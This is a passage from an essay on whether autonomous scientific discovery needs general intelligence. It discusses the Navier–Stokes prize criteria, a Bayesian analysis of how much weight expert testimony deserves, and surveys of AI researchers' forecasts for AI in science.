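Exact criteria can also fail to settle whether a correct answer is the one mathematicians wanted. The Clay Institute's 2000 description of the Navier–Stokes problem allowed a smooth outside force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". The criteria also did not specify how much help a machine could have. OpenAI's paper lists the company as its only author, and *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* objects that this hides which parts came from the agents, the staff and earlier researchers.

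Criteria for the necessity claim would therefore have to cover more than the discovery. Before a trial, the two sides could agree on which decisions people may make, and have someone independent record every decision people do make. They could also give the system unfamiliar tasks outside its field, and agree on a score below which they would not call it generally intelligent. A defender could not then call a system generally intelligent if it had scored below that threshold, and a critic could not call it a mere tool if the record showed that it had made the important decisions. They would still disagree about borderline scores and the importance of the discovery.

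The developers would have to report failures as well. In June 2025 Davis complained that the AlphaEvolve team had tried more than 50 problems but published the statements of only the 13 on which the system beat the best known result. The team had also not said how much human time or how many attempts each success took. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a success came from the system or from people who kept adjusting it until something worked.

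## How far the earlier record should lower confidence

Some people who doubt that discovery needs general intelligence point to the earlier record. Experts were sure that other tasks needed it, but machines without it went on to beat the world chess champion, translate between languages and label photographs. The doubters conclude that expert certainty about discovery deserves little weight. The experts could still be right, because the argument concerns only how much their belief should count as evidence.

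### A worked example

Suppose a person has no opinion of her own and gives the claim about discovery a 50% chance. She then hears experts assert it. Let a be how often experts make such a claim about tasks that really do need general intelligence, and b how often they make it about tasks that don't. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is

P = 0.5a / (0.5a + 0.5b) = a / (a + b)

All the figures here are illustrative. If a is 90% and b is 60%, P is 0.9/1.5, or 60%. Suppose 100 tasks need general intelligence and 100 don't. Experts claim that 90 of the first group and 60 of the second need it, so 90 of their 150 claims are right.

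The answer depends heavily on b:

| How often experts make the claim about tasks that don't need general intelligence (b) | Probability after hearing the claim, with a at 90% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the experts' testimony leaves her confidence unchanged. A bad record can therefore make expert testimony worthless as evidence, but the testimony counts against the claim only if experts make the claim more often when it is false than when it is true. Experts' mistakes about chess don't show that they are wrong about discovery.

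A person's starting confidence affects their final confidence more than the testimony does. With a at 90% and b at 60%, someone who began at 80% because of other arguments would end at 86%, and someone who began at 20% would end at 27%.

### How little a few cases can settle

Nobody has measured b. Suppose researchers picked four tasks at random from those that turned out not to need general intelligence, and found that experts had said three of them did. If every value of b seemed equally likely beforehand, there would now be a 95% chance that b lies between 28% and 95%. With a still at 90%, P would range from 76% down to 49%, so the experts could be quite a good guide or no guide at all.

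Two selection effects make the real cases less reliable evidence than a random sample. First, people remember chess because the claim about it failed in public, and they forget the many tasks, such as scheduling flights, that machines took over without much argument about intelligence. Leaving those tasks out makes b look higher than it is. Second, a narrow machine can refute a claim of this kind, but nothing can confirm one until people agree that some machine is generally intelligent and that narrow ones will never catch up. If experts had made ten such claims and seven were true, the record today might still consist of three failures and no successes. For the same reason, nobody has data on a. If a were 70% instead of 90%, the 60% in the worked example would fall to 54%.

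### Which past tasks resemble discovery

The strength of the record also depends on which tasks it includes. Chess is the clearest failure of the old claim, since the rules are fixed and the winning machine could do nothing else. Naming the main object in a photograph is nearly as clear, but translation is much less so. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs broad knowledge, and the systems that best handle his kind of sentence are broad language models. Someone who thinks today's language models are generally intelligent could even count translation in favour of the old claim, although a modest model solved most of the Winograd puzzles in 2019, which is evidence against that reading.

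So if discovery is like chess, the record is a strong reason to ignore experts who say that it needs general intelligence. The record is a weaker reason if discovery is more like translation, where past experts found a real requirement but exaggerated it. Suppose, again for illustration, that b is 80% for tasks with fixed rules and 40% for tasks that draw on broad knowledge. Hearing the claim would then raise a person's confidence in it from 50% to 53% in the first case and to 69% in the second.

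Science contains both kinds of task. Predicting a protein's shape and finding a formal proof have exact criteria of success, as chess does. Deciding which odd result matters, or which distant field holds the missing fact, is closer to working out where a toy box can be. A whole research programme includes many tasks of the second kind, so translation is probably a better comparison than chess for the claim that autonomous discovery requires general intelligence.

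### What AI researchers forecast for science

Most of the famous old claims came from a few individuals, whereas AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI researchers at a time. Some of its questions concern science directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Each gave dates and probabilities for four of 39 tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

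| Milestone | Even chance by | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Given a question in machine learning, produce a paper fit for a leading conference, with no more human input | 2042 | Not shown; in a July 2026 test, experts rejected both attempts |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Partly; models prove such theorems, but people choose most of the problems |
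| Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | Not reached |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, with no more human input | 2050 | Solved, but with human guidance |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | After 2050 | Not reached |

A strict judge could say the mathematical milestone is still open, because the question ruled out further help and people steered the work on both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Still, the work is far closer to the milestone than a 2050 forecast would suggest after three years. If the chance of success were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2050 would imply only about a 7% chance by 2026.

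A newer panel was also surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Again assuming a constant yearly chance, that implies about 6% for the first year, and AI did so within that year. The experts disagreed widely, though. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter only 30%.

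The order of events is more revealing than the dates. In 2023, the researchers expected an acceptable machine-learning paper eight years before a solution to a famous mathematical problem, and so far the reverse has happened. The forecasters seem to have ranked the tasks by how hard people find them, and people find a Millennium problem vastly harder than a conference paper. It helps machines that Lean can check a proof, whereas no software can determine whether a paper is worth reading.

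They also placed the mathematical milestone three years after machines would do everything better than people. That gap is small compared with the spread of answers, and the two questions went to different, though overlapping, groups. But it suggests that the researchers, taken together, did not expect such a result long before fully general machines, and the result came while machines still could not do many ordinary jobs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100. Both surveys set a much higher bar than the necessity claim does for general intelligence, so the results machines have achieved don't refute that claim, but they do weaken any forecast that ties great results to machines that can do everything.

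These surveys are weak evidence of what experts believe. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task, the answer was 17 years away, but it was 34 years away when they asked how likely this was by given years. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted replied.

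Experts also sometimes predict advances too early. Herbert Simon's chess prediction was thirty years too early. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers who had answered the 2016 survey moved their date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076 when asked again in 2019. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. But the expected date for automating the job of AI researcher moved roughly 22 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the year ChatGPT became widely known. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The forecasts move earlier and later with the news, so they give little reason to trust a confident date or a confident "never".

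### What the record undermines

The earlier record should most lower confidence in claims that rest on intuition. Hofstadter's guess that a champion chess program would have to be generally intelligent rested on a feeling about what chess involves, and many people have the same feeling about discovery. AI researchers have grown wary of such feelings. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, an essay from November 2026, concludes that "intelligence isn't exactly what you might have thought it is" and says that researchers will now name very few concrete tasks as surely out of AI's reach for the near future.

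The record also undermines the inference that a machine must do a task the way people do. Grandmasters consider only a few moves, but Deep Blue won mainly by search. So the fact that Einstein needed general intelligence to find relativity is very weak evidence that a machine would.

Arguments from a specific feature of discovery are in a better position, because other people can check whether the feature is there and whether it matters. For example, *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that a system with 99.99% accuracy per step would still be unreliable over thousands of steps. If errors are independent, such a system would get a 1,000-step argument right about 90% of the time and a 10,000-step argument only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that nothing catches the errors along the way. The proof checker Lean does catch them, so a system can discard a bad step and try another.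 *The Shape of Math To Come* also predicted that mathematicians would move towards formal checking. The argument keeps much of its force in a laboratory, where a mistake in the first month may not show until the sixth.

Bar-Hillel's argument failed in a similar way, because machines acquired the knowledge he thought they could not. Feature arguments about discovery are most likely to fail at the same point. For example, the shortage of great discoveries to learn from may not matter if ordinary ones are enough. Edward Witten's doubt about the Yang–Mills mass gap, for which he sees no groundwork to build on, is easy to test. If a machine soon proves the mass gap without such groundwork, it will be clear that he was wrong and why.

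### The reply that the record is irrelevant

A defender of the necessity claim can say that the earlier cases differ from autonomous discovery because people had already done the part that takes general intelligence. They picked chess, wrote down what winning means, collected translated sentences or labelled a million photographs, and a narrow machine did the rest. On this view, the record shows only that narrow machines can succeed after people have done that part, and a machine that discovers things alone has nobody to do it.

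The 2026 proofs are open to the same reply, since people had stated the problems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay by a mathematician, argues that the main purpose of mathematics is to find significant truths and understand how they connect, and that proof is how mathematicians validate discoveries. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. The essay notes that mathematicians have mostly forgotten his original proof, whereas the framework Évariste Galois built around the same question transformed algebra.

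This reply is better than insisting that discovery is special, because it explains why the earlier claims failed. It is most convincing for a machine at King's Level 5, which must find its own problems across all of science. Level 4 allows some of that preparation. People can also prepare a machine for a field without knowing what it will find, as Adam's builders did.

The amount of preparation can also shrink, as it did between Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which needed only the rules of chess. Those rules are short, and nobody has written a comparable list for immunology, so the defender may be right that the shrinking will stop somewhere in science. But the defender then has to argue from a specific feature of discovery where it will stop and why.
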